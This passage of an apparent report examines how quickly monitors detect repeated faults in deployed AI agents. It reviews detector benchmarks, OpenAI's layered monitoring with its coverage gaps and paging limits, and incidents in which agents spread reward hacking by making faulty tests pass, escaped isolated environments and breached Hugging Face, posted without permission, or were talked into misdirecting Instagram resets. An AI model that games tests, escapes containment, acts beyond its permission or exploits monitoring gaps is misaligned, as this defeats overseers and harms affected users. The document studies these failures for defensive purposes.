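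These calls appeared in 47% of failed runs and 32% of successful ones. The researchers followed 1,606 episodes in which they could tell what the agent had been trying to reach. Agents that recovered lost a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens before a grounded retry, meaning a successful attempt with the right file or package. In 30.3% of episodes, the agent never retried and continued for a median of 18 more steps before failing the task.

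The detector StateMirror lists what must be true for a proposed action to work and looks up those facts without running the action. For example, if a program imports a function, StateMirror checks whether the package contains it. In a test on 2,508 actions from failed runs of four coding agents, StateMirror caught 72% of the actions with false assumptions and wrongly flagged 6% of the others. The best of three language-model judges, by F1, caught 53% and wrongly flagged 30%. That judge took nearly 18 seconds for a typical action, while StateMirror took 1.5 milliseconds and used no tokens.

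The live test is more informative about false alarms because it included ordinary actions in their natural proportions. Over 385 tasks, StateMirror checked 3,829 actions and issued 50 warnings. In 46 of those cases, the action failed immediately, confirming the warning. At most four warnings were false, or about one per thousand actions. At that rate, a detector would give the refund shop about ten false alerts a day.

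In another test on 79 tasks, StateMirror blocked the faulty actions and told the agent what was wrong. This reduced running time by 15.8% and token use by 11.8%, but the number of tasks solved stayed at 48.

A similar check on the refund agent would miss a refund sent to the wrong card, because the order exists and the card is on the customer's profile.

### Errors that spread between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents, on whether agents learn to cheat from each other. Each agent had to solve a programming task in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions prohibited code that special-cased the tests and told agents to report the problem if they could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

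When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of submitted code, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code from six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% in the last round when they posted warnings.

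Neighbours work on the same problem, so shared circumstances could explain part of the gap between 44% and 2%. Experiments that changed only the record provide better evidence that cheating spreads. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of them, adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96%.

The effect is not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks that worked on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the rates may be quite different for agents that handle refunds.

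Still, the experiments show two ways agents' errors can fail to be independent. One is a shared instruction. The first cheats in the teams came mainly from a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record when it was left out. A badly worded line in the refund agent's shared prompt could have the same effect.

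Errors can also spread through a shared record, such as the refund agent's memory of past cases. Suppose the agent makes an average of ten wrong refunds a day, but half are copies of earlier ones from the same day, because each wrong refund leads to an average of 0.5 more. Twenty or more wrong refunds would then occur on about one day in 12, compared with about one in 290 if errors were independent. A monitor that raises an alarm at twenty would go off far more often than its designer intended, although the agent's average error rate is unchanged. If each error led to more than one other on average, the number would keep growing.

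Catching an error does not necessarily stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw the cheat in the record still copied the approach. The refund shop should therefore keep blocked refunds out of any memory the agent uses for examples, although Vaid did not test whether removing rejected work helps. Starting with a clean conversation did seem to help. On a new problem, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again. When fresh agents took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% for agents who had never seen an accepted cheat.

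Two other studies suggest that related errors are common even without copying. One of them, *ProbeAgent* (2026), collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and surrounding software, and found that related combinations shared more types of failure. Replacing a model with a closely related one may therefore leave the same fault in place.

*DeepEdu-F* (2026) examined a run of 500 tasks in which the agent could add a lesson after each failure. Of the agent's 142 failures, 81% resembled at least one later failure and 12% resembled at least twenty. The study measured resemblance by text similarity, and tasks from one dataset are likely to produce similar text, so these figures may overstate how often the agent repeated the same error.

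### From single runs to a repeated fault

The detectors in these tests evaluate one run or one action at a time. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, classifies anomaly detectors by whether they flag a whole run or a specific part of one. It has no category for detectors that flag patterns across runs.

We can still use single-run results to estimate roughly how long the refund fault would last, if we assume that each detector catches misdirected refunds as often as it caught the faults in its own test. We also assume that the shop applies Page's test to the stream of flagged and unflagged runs, tuned to detect a rise in wrong refunds from 0.1% to 1% with one false alarm per hundred days.

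| Detector | Faulty runs caught | Sound runs flagged | False alerts a day | Time to alarm | Wrong refunds by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, clinic test | 96% | 3% | 330 | 1.4 days | 140 |
| Trajectory Guard | 91% | 5% | 500 | 2.3 days | 230 |
| TrajAD | 83% | 17% | 1,700 | 11 days | 1,100 |

TrajAD's row is based on the assumption that its mistakes fall equally on sound and faulty runs. The three detectors catch fairly similar shares of faulty runs, but their delays differ by a factor of eight, mainly because of how many sound runs they flag. Halving the number of sound runs TraceAegis flags would bring the alarm forward by about sixteen hours, compared with only about two hours if it caught every faulty run.

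These estimates are probably optimistic, because natural faults can be much harder to detect than injected ones. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* also tested its monitors on failures that nobody had injected. The monitors had looked much more effective on injected faults, but here they ranked faulty runs no better than chance and caught one of three fabrications, though the sample was tiny.

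Test sets also contain far more faults than real traffic does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) compares published evaluations. It lists TraceAegis's test set as about half attacks and lists no test of the detector under changed conditions. Because of the base-rate problem, a detector with 97% precision on such a set would have about 3% precision on the refund agent's normal traffic.

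Natural faults create a different problem, because someone has to decide which runs are faulty. *OpenClawBench* (2026) contains 31,264 runs by OpenClaw agents, labelled by a language model. In a sample of 300 runs that people also labelled, 25 were anomalous, and the human labellers disagreed with each other on 22. A detector could hardly score well against such uncertain labels. Misdirected refunds would be easier to label, because the shop has an exact rule.

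Some studies look beyond a single run. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks cover only single sessions, and introduces one with attacks spread over several sessions, in which each message looks harmless. But an attacker's messages serve a common plan, whereas the refund fault is one step repeated for unrelated customers, so the benchmark does not test whether a detector would catch that kind of fault. The search by Stein, Brown and colleagues for six related requests among 600 has the same limitation.

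*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system for finding problems such as the same unnecessary step repeated across thousands of runs. The system groups similar steps from all runs and lets engineers search their full text. It might group misdirected refunds with correct ones, since only the destination differs. A search comparing destinations with payment methods would separate them, if someone thought to run it. Dar does not measure how soon the system would reveal a new fault.

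*Agent Drift* (2026) reports that simulated agents' behaviour had changed detectably after a median of 73 interactions. This figure depends on the simulation's assumptions, so it can't show how quickly a monitor would detect a fault in a real agent.

Li ran the most similar experiments, introducing a change into a long stream of graded items and measuring false alarms, detections and delay. On one of the two datasets, the best method raised a false alarm on 3% of unchanged streams and detected 97% of the changes. But the items were pieces of text, and these changes were in the model that graded them, not in an agent's actions.

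As of December 2026, no published test appears to plant one rare fault in a long stream of ordinary agent transactions and count the wrong actions before the alarm. A researcher could build one fairly easily by taking 100,000 refunds that staff have already checked, changing the destination in 1% of them from a random point onward, and running each detector on the stream. Repeating this with different starting points would show how much the detection delay varies. Running the detectors on unchanged streams would give the false-alarm rate, although confirming a rate as low as one per million transactions would take several million refunds.

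## What monitors in use and surveys report

Companies that monitor deployed agents can seldom tell what share of faults they catch, because nobody knows how many the traffic contained. They can still measure how much traffic a monitor covers, how many alerts it raises and how soon someone responds. OpenAI has published all three measures for its own agents, starting with those its employees use to write code.

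### OpenAI's monitor in March 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that covered 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic and reviewed each run within 30 minutes after it ended. Over five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level.

That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for one person to read. If the total was 20 million runs, the monitor raised one moderate alert per 20,000 runs, and at that rate the refund shop would get one every two days. The rate may be low because the agents behaved well or because the monitor missed much of what they did wrong.

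The zero at the top level is just as ambiguous. When a monitor finds no failures in n runs, statisticians can still put a limit on the true failure rate, with 95% confidence:

true rate < 3 / (r × n)

Here r is the share of such failures that the monitor would recognize. For 20 million runs and a perfect monitor, the limit is one run in 6.7 million. If the monitor recognizes only a tenth of the failures, the limit is one in 670,000. Without a value for r, the formula gives no limit. It also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful when every run uses the same model.

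Outside testers later found gaps in the coverage, and Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that about 10% of the coding traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July. If a gap of that size were random, it would hardly matter for a repeated error, since the refund shop's best-case delay would rise only from 2.4 hours to 2.7. But if the unreviewed tenth were all the requests that come in by phone, and the fault affected only those, the monitor would miss every wrong refund.

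### A delay counted from the end of the run

OpenAI's 30 minutes started when a run ended, whereas detection delay starts at the first wrong action. The two are related by

detection delay = (length of run − time of first wrong action) + review time

A refund conversation might last two minutes, so a review within half an hour of its end comes within about half an hour of the wrong refund. A coding agent may work for much longer. If it makes its first mistake one hour into a 20-hour run, an alert from an on-time review can come 19.5 hours after the mistake. If the agent repeats the mistake every ten minutes, it will have made it about 115 times by the end of the run.

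### Whole runs, and a small replay test

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model built to work alone for very long periods took unwanted actions that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI then paused access, wrote new tests based on what had happened, and built a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops.

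Such a monitor can catch violations that no single step reveals. It can also pause a session and alert the user, who examines the session and lets the model continue if the alarm was false. A monitor that works during the run doesn't have to wait for it to end, which removes the largest part of the delay in the 20-hour example.

Asking the user works when the user is a programmer who wants to know what the agent is doing to her files. It would fail at the refund shop, where the user is the customer and would approve the refund to her Mastercard. The shop would have to send the alert to its refunds manager instead.

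OpenAI tested the new monitor by replaying a small set of internal situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low in severity, but it gave no detection rates. Because of randomness, the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. The situations also came from the same period of use that had prompted the redesign, so new kinds of failure might be harder to catch.

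"Low severity" is also less reassuring when an error repeats than when it happens once. In one of the missed cases, all of the model's commands had stalled, and it tried to end every process it had permission to end on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect, but a repeat of it might take effect.

OpenAI restored limited access after the test and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. It had deliberately made the first version cautious and was still adjusting it to interrupt people less often.

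### The system OpenAI described in October

By the autumn, OpenAI had extended monitoring well beyond its coding agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, sets out four layers, from light screening to resource-intensive investigation. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes what each layer examines. The last column of the table shows how a similar layer might handle the refund fault.

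| Layer | What it examines | Likely use against misdirected refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Small, since an honest misreading of the policy may leave no suspicious pattern |
| 1. Model-based reviewer | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Good, if the reviewer knows the refund policy |
| 2. Investigative agent | The wider context, with code to examine the evidence | Good, since it can compare the destination with the order |
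| 3. Automated investigation | Network logs, system records and past incidents | Good, if those records include payments |

The probes are small classifiers that OpenAI has tuned to catch as much misbehaviour as possible, even if that means more false alarms. SecurityWeek reported that they inspect the model's activity at every token it produces. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag to the next layer, because the probes may miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

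Even if the probes never reacted to a misdirected refund, that sample would let the refund shop's reviewer see one in twenty of them. On average, the reviewer would see the first after 20 wrong refunds, or 4.8 hours. Without the sample, it might never see one.

Employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer. So does traffic from frontier reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI trains its most advanced models by rewarding successful attempts. The reviewer checks both at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart. At that interval, the agent in the 20-hour run could have repeated its mistake three or four times before a check, instead of 115 times.

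In one part of the system, alignment reviewers compare reports from different cases to find recurring patterns, according to NDTV Profit. If the reviewer recognized the five misdirected refunds it sampled each day as errors, someone comparing the reports would soon notice that they had the same cause. But a refund that the reviewer considers correct never produces a report, so the comparison would miss it.

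### How quickly people respond

High-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training staff within 15 minutes when paging is on, and some critical alerts pause the workload automatically. But Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from running paging around the clock for everything. Only alerts from frontier training can page staff at any hour. Alerts from other traffic can page them only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched paging off for internal Codex traffic.

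If the refund shop paged its staff only from nine to five on weekdays, an alert raised at a random moment would wait an average of 15 hours, mostly because of weekends. The agent would make more than 60 wrong refunds in that time. OpenAI is working on a rule that pauses the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. The fifteen-minute halt rule in the refund agent's configuration uses the same idea.

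OpenAI reported that in September a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Monitors flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning to strengthen its containment. This response was fast, but the violation was also easy to recognize, because any connection at all justified an alarm. A refund to an unusual card is harder to recognize as a problem, because it looks suspicious only to someone who knows the policy.

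A second replay provides the other timing. In July, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and later broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI ran the recorded behaviour past its new monitors, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff could have stopped the agents in that time, which seems likely. However, the result is a reconstruction of a case that OpenAI had studied closely before it improved the system.

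Part of the improvement came from starting to monitor the evaluations. Diario TI notes that OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on them when the incident began. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that monitoring has since covered every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and all internal Codex traffic. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) claimed that monitoring also covered most internal and external deployments, including all internal ones that use tools.

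Companies that pay to use OpenAI's models get a reduced version of this monitoring. It covers the most capable models when they are used with tools, and it can pause a conversation or alert the customer's security team. It does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. It also checks for deception and unauthorized action in general, so the refund shop would still have to check whether its agent follows the shop's own policy.

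The October post gives no detection rates either, but it compares monitors built on three versions of GPT-5.6. Those built on Sol caught significantly more than those built on Terra or Luna. OpenAI attributes part of the difference to a prompt it had optimized for Sol. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledged that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. It also warned that results from its researchers' work may not hold in other settings, which would include refunds.

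### Codenotary's 210,000 alerts a day

Codenotary, which sells a monitor called AgentMon, says it watches more than three million agent interactions a day for business customers and flags about 7% of them, which Techzine puts at around 210,000 events a day. The flagged events include exposed passwords, attempts to act outside approved limits, runaway tasks and abnormal retries. Codenotary says most came from unexpected behaviour in legitimate work and a minority from malware and outside attacks.

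These are the vendor's own numbers, and they don't include the share of alerts that pointed to a real problem, which matters most to a customer. Codenotary also counts interactions, whereas OpenAI counted runs. If a run has five interactions and each has an independent 7% chance of being flagged, about 30% of runs will contain at least one flag.

Reading the alerts would take a very large staff. The table is based on eight-hour shifts with no breaks. It also includes the refund shop, assuming that a similar monitor flagged 7% of the shop's 10,000 daily runs.

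| Time per alert | People needed for 210,000 alerts | People needed for the shop's 700 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 220 | 0.7 |
| 1 minute | 440 | 1.5 |
| 5 minutes | 2,200 | 7.3 |

A person can see in half a minute that an agent has sent the same call forty times. Judging a refund probably takes closer to five minutes, because someone has to open the order and check how the customer paid.

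Codenotary's alerts are spread over many customers, so no single team faces all of them. Many alerts probably also share a cause. If a badly configured agent sends a password to an outside service in every run, it could trigger a thousand alerts that a single repair would stop. The number of distinct causes would be a much better guide to the workload than the number of events, but Codenotary has not reported it.

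### Reproducing a reported failure

After someone reports an error, the company has to find out whether it recurs and whether a fix works. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, has automated much of this for Moneybot, its AI financial assistant. *Autohealing Moneybot* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that many of Moneybot's failures are intermittent, so one successful rerun proves very little.

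In Block's example, a customer asks whether she has a personal or a business account, and Moneybot answers "personal" by guessing from the conversation instead of looking it up. Block's system turns a report of such a failure into a synthetic conversation and runs it ten times on a test account. If the failure appears only once, the system runs more tests, up to a total of twenty. The invariant being tested is that Moneybot must not state the account type unless a tool returned it. Checking this requires a language model, which grades each answer.

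If the failure appears, other agents diagnose it and propose a fix, and the system then repeats the test with the same number of runs. Engineers decide what counts as good behaviour and which changes to release. In about three months, the system helped produce more than 40 verified fixes, and more than 100 other reported failures could no longer be reproduced.

Ten runs before a fix and ten after are enough to test it on a frequent error. Suppose the error occurs in five of the first ten runs and none of the second ten. If the fix had done nothing, all five errors would fall in the first batch by chance only about once in 60 times. If there were only two errors before the fix and none after, the chance would be about one in four, so the fix might well be useless.

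An error that occurs in a tenth of attempts has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten runs, so some of the 100 failures that no longer reproduce could still be happening to customers. However, Nguyen and colleagues attribute the result to improvements in the underlying system, and a person reviews cases that do not reproduce.

The method would suit the refund fault. The agent mishandles half of the requests that name a disallowed card, so ten test requests of that kind would almost certainly expose the fault. But Block's system starts from a report, and the refund shop's customers have no reason to make one. The system can shorten the time from report to repair, but it doesn't shorten the time from the first wrong refund to the report.

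### How many companies monitor their agents

Many companies with agents have no monitoring of this kind. New Relic, another vendor of monitoring software, surveyed 2,575 IT and engineering staff worldwide with the research firm ETR (Young, 2026, *Announcing the 2026 Observability Forecast*). According to Under30CEO, 44% of all respondents said they monitor agentic systems, compared with 38% of the 278 in financial services. A sample of 278 has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

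New Relic also found that 22% of financial firms run agents with no monitoring. If these firms and the 38% that monitor agents are separate groups that together include every financial firm with agents, then more than a third of financial firms with agents do not monitor them. 77% of all respondents and 75% of those in finance expect to monitor agentic systems within a year, though plans of this kind often slip.

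The survey also asked about serious outages, which respondents typically found in 41 minutes and fixed in another 54. In finance, the times were 35 and 49 minutes. These figures don't measure how quickly companies notice a malfunctioning agent, because detecting an outage is very different from detecting a wrong action that causes no obvious failure.

Page's test detects a payment service outage much sooner than it detects the refund fault. When the payment service is down, every refund fails. Each failure adds 2.303 to the running sum, so the sum reaches the threshold of 13.8 after six refunds, which is less than a minute of traffic. The refund fault affects one transaction in a hundred and takes 980 transactions to detect. In 41 minutes, the shop would see only about three wrong refunds among 285 transactions, far too few to trigger a statistical alarm at that threshold. The shop could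 find the fault that soon only through an invariant check or a lucky observation.

Unlike the misdirected refunds, outages also prompt complaints. An average time to detection includes only problems that somebody eventually found. Nearly every serious outage is counted because nobody can overlook it, but a wrong refund that no one notices has no detection time to report. Even a survey with direct questions about silent errors would therefore make detection look faster than it is.

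### Whether monitoring can work at scale

In July 2026, Srikumar argued that the infrastructure for monitoring agents in real time is not yet mature enough for the volume and complexity of the agents that companies deploy, based on the costs of logging, computing and human review. The need for monitoring is growing, because the share of agents' tools that take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

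A bank that uses agents to take on new clients would have to log every model call, reasoning step and tool call. Srikumar considers this impractical and adds that the records are spread across companies that do not share them. A later survey by Splunk, Cisco's monitoring business, supports the concern about cost. IT-Online's *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (2026) reports that 57% of the 2,050 respondents said their telemetry, the data they collect about their systems, had cost more than the infrastructure it monitored.

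That figure covers all telemetry, with or without agents, and comes from a company that sells a way to control it. Companies have kept buying more despite high costs. In Grafana Labs' *The State of Observability, 2026* (2026), a survey of 300 IT decision-makers, 78% had increased monitoring spending in the past year and 73% expected to do so again.

Storage is a minor problem for the refund shop. If an average trace contains 5,000 tokens, or roughly 20 kilobytes of text, a day's traces take up 200 megabytes and a year's would fit on a phone. The objection is more serious for agents that work for days or pass tasks between several companies.

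**Computing.** Anthropic's classifiers, which check a model's output for policy violations, originally added 23% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and keeping the expensive analysis for suspicious cases. OpenAI's layers follow the same principle. With two layers, the cost per run is

total cost = c₀ + [f + s(1 − f)] × c₁

where c₀ is the cost of the light check and c₁ the cost of the full review, f is the share of runs that the light check flags, and s is the share of the remainder that the monitor samples at random. Suppose the light check costs 0.5% as much as the run itself and the full review 20%. If the check flags 2% of runs and the monitor samples 5% of the rest, monitoring adds 1.9% to the cost of the agent, compared with 20% for reviewing everything.

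The cost of computing looks like the weakest of the three objections, at least for large developers. But OpenAI has not published what its system costs, and its cheapest layer reads the model's internal activity, which a customer renting the model usually can't do. The saving also comes from looking less closely at runs that seem ordinary, which include those with the refund fault. Without the random sample, monitoring in this example would cost only 0.9%, but misdirected refunds might never reach the full review.

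People still have to review alerts and decide what they mean. Srikumar compares this with cybersecurity, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day and 71% of those in security operations centres report burnout. Reviewing an agent's work can be harder, because the reviewer has to know the business to tell a defensible decision from a wrong one.

The evidence supports this objection more than the others. OpenAI can have an agent investigate alerts before its staff see them, but it still gets too many false alarms to page people at all hours. If Codenotary's figures are accurate, reviewing the alerts would take hundreds of people. Many companies also can't measure how good an agent's work is, which leaves reviewers little basis for judging it. In Splunk's survey, 56% of respondents said they could not measure things like the quality of a model's responses.

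Like Partnership on AI's framework, Srikumar recommends matching the amount of monitoring to the risk. Companies should also choose what to log instead of recording every step.

A single shop can probably also keep the review manageable. In the earlier estimate, a detector as good as TraceAegis produced about 330 false alerts and ten real ones on a normal day. Suppose a second model, with access to the refund policy and the order records, dismisses 95% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the real ones. Staff then have about 26 alerts to read, nine of them real, which takes a little over two hours at five minutes each. Even at ten times the price per item that Li paid in *Who Drifted*, the second model would cost about $5 a day. This works only if the second model doesn't share the first one's mistakes and interprets the policy correctly. If it also treats any card on the customer's profile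 as acceptable, it will dismiss the nine alerts that staff most need to see.

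## How long real failures ran before they were found

In April and May 2026, Meta's AI support tool for Instagram made the same mistake on as many as 20,225 accounts before the company noticed. Few published failures resemble the refund fault so closely, because ordinary customers used the tool, each transaction looked like a normal account recovery, and the mistake recurred across thousands of separate requests.

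### Six weeks of password resets

People who were locked out of Instagram could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the system should have refused if the address in the request differed from the one on the account. Because of a bug, it sent the link to the address in the request anyway. Anyone who received a link could reset the password and log in, unless the account's owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

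Attackers needed little skill. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which hackers demonstrated the method. The attacker used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to appear to be near the account owner's home town. The attacker then requested a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time reset code to that address.

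The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give 17 April as the date of the breach and 31 May as the date Meta discovered it, a delay of 44 days. Meta disabled the tool the same day it discovered the breach and cancelled every reset link that the faulty route had produced. A circuit breaker that stopped the tool as soon as Meta discovered the breach would therefore have prevented very little.

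Attackers took over 20,225 accounts in 44 days, an average of about 460 a day, or 19 an hour, but the pace probably varied a lot. Krebs on Security reports that instructions began spreading on Telegram, a messaging service, on 31 May, which means many of the takeovers may have happened in the last weekend. If half of them did, attackers took over about 240 accounts a day before that weekend and about 5,000 a day during it.

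The figure of 20,225 is an upper bound on the number of victims, because Meta included some accounts whose real owners may have used the tool themselves. The number of wrong actions could be higher, because Meta counted only accounts without two-factor authentication that an unauthorized person had probably entered. The hackers said their method failed on accounts with that protection, so they had evidently tried some. Any link the tool sent during those attempts was also a wrong action, even though it didn't get the hackers into the account.

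The start date is uncertain too. *Meta patches AI flaw that enabled Instagram account takeovers* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that the method had circulated among hackers for months. Meta's date may only mark the earliest misuse it found in its records.

Meta's letter does not identify what alerted the company, but the timing suggests it was outsiders. On the weekend of the discovery, hackers put pro-Iranian images on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reports that many security researchers publicized the method on X that same weekend. An internal monitor could have raised its first alert then too, but that seems unlikely after six weeks without one.

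The hackers said the method had also been used to take short account names with a total resale value of more than half a million dollars. Thieves who can sell such names have good reason to keep the method secret, so the fault may have come to light only because some of the attackers wanted publicity and defaced famous accounts.

### What would have caught the Instagram fault

The relevant invariant is that a reset link goes only to an address that was on the account before the request. Enforcing it on every request would have stopped the first wrong link. Meta already had this rule, but its system didn't enforce it on one code path. A company therefore needs a way to detect when a check has stopped working.

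The easiest way to catch this kind of bug is to try to break the rule. Once a day, a program could ask the tool to reset a test account and give an address that isn't on file. If a link arrives, the check has failed, and the program can switch the tool off. This would have exposed the bug within a day of when it was introduced, possibly before any attacker found it. The refund shop's nightly test requests serve the same purpose.

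Reconciliation would have been slower but would have covered real traffic. Every night, a program separate from the support tool could have compared the addresses that received reset links with the addresses on the accounts. At the average pace, this would have revealed the fault after about 460 accounts, or 2% of the eventual total. The program would have needed the address on each account from before the reset request. The attackers had the assistant link a new address to the account, so by evening the address on the account might have matched the one that received the link.

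Meta seems to have had the records for such a comparison. Its letter to Nebraska, dated five days after the discovery, gives the number of potentially affected users in that state. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security) reports that Meta filed the total with Maine the same day. If Meta could count the wrong resets in five days, it could probably have looked for them every night.

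Monitoring for unusual behaviour would have been less dependable. In a claim reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta wrote in its March announcement of AI support features that its AI could recognize a takeover from a combination of changes that each look harmless alone: access from a new location, a new password and edits to the profile. The attackers used a VPN, so their location did not look unfamiliar. A new password is normal after a recovery, and a thief who wants to sell the account name can leave the profile alone for a while.

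A count across all recoveries might have worked better, but Meta has not published the tool's traffic. Suppose it handled 100,000 requests a day, 5,000 of them from honest users who had lost access to their old email address. Another 460 would be more than six times the chance variation in the daily number, so the monitor would detect them within a day or two if honest traffic was steady. If the attackers began with ten accounts a day, the count would miss them, but the invariant would still catch them because Meta says the system should have rejected every request that gave an unknown address.

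Meta says the support tool worked as intended and the bug was in a separate part of the code. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are eager to help and that attackers can talk them into granting access, just as they can human support staff. If the attackers persuaded the model to ignore a rule, Meta could address the problem by training it to resist persuasion. If the address check failed, that training would not be enough, because the model would also have needed access to the address on file.

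Meta's explanation fits the published method, which involved no elaborate persuasion, but it is a narrow defense of the tool. The tool had the authority to start a reset for anyone's account and relied entirely on a check elsewhere to establish who was asking, which is the confused deputy problem again. Whichever component was at fault, the failure lasted 44 days because nobody was comparing the tool's completed transactions with the account records, or if someone was, nobody acted on the result.

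### An accounting agent's expensive hour

Another agent made about three-quarters as many wrong actions in roughly a thousandth of the time. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* recounts the case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's company for investigating security breaches. With no attacker involved, an accounting agent got into a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other software in less than an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted ongoing business transactions.

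Help Net Security does not report what started the loop, or who or what ended it. The case therefore shows roughly how long the loop ran, but not how long it took to detect.

The earliest useful signal was probably the number of calls. The agent made at least 250 a minute at about $3.33 each. A cap of 500 calls an hour would have stopped it after two minutes and about $1,700. If the calls were identical, a loop detector with OpenClaw's default limit of 30 repeats would have stopped it after seven seconds and $100.

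An alert based on spending would have come much too late. InfoQ (2026) points out that Amazon's log of cloud requests records a call within minutes, while the cost appears in billing data a day later. The accounting agent may have used a different cloud provider, but with a similar lag and nothing else to stop it, the loop would have cost about $1.2 million by the time the first hour's charges appeared.

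The refund agent's spending limit avoids this lag because it adds up refunds before the agent pays them. To limit an agent's own running costs, a company can likewise multiply the number of calls by their list price instead of waiting for the bill.

### Knight Capital, a precedent without AI

Long before anyone deployed AI agents, automated systems were making costly errors by rapidly repeating transactions that looked valid. One such failure cost the US trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out the causes in its 2013 order against the firm.

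Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using years earlier. The new customer orders activated this function, which did not stop sending orders to the market when it had bought or sold enough. To fill 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent more than four million orders, or about 1,500 a second.

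As with the refund fault, each transaction passed the checks at the receiving end, because the exchanges had no reason to reject a properly formed order from a firm with permission to trade. Only Knight could compare the orders it sent with the 212 its customers had placed. It could easily have written an invariant requiring that the shares traded for a customer never exceed the shares ordered.

Knight's systems also sent staff 97 automated emails before the market opened that morning, identifying an error connected with the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees did not usually read them. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading.

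Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, so the old function began running on those as well. Withdrawing the system's permission to trade would have been safer than repairing it while it was trading. This supports AWS's advice to revoke a malfunctioning agent's permissions before investigating.

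Knight's case shows how quickly a fault can do damage and how people can ignore warnings. But the fault was easier to notice than a misdirected refund, because large unintended positions appear in a trading firm's accounts almost immediately.

### Two hours of exposed data inside Meta

A single mistake by an agent can keep doing harm even if the agent never repeats it. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes an incident in Meta's internal systems, separate from the Instagram failure. An engineer asked a technical question on a company forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyze it. The agent posted an answer without permission. An employee followed the advice, which exposed large amounts of company and user data to engineers who weren't authorized to see it.

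The exposure lasted about two hours, and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed the incident. Neither account identifies who or what noticed the problem, so the two hours cover both detection and repair.

The agent's one wrong action was a forum post that nobody had approved, and a person carried out the harmful step. A monitor that covered only the agent's tool calls would have recorded the post, which was an early signal but would hardly have looked urgent. An alarm on the data system would have been better, because one change there suddenly gave many people access to sensitive records. For the refund shop, the equivalent would be an agent that gives staff the wrong refund rule. Staff could then repeat the mistake even if all the agent's own payments were correct.

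### The Hugging Face intrusion, timed from both sides

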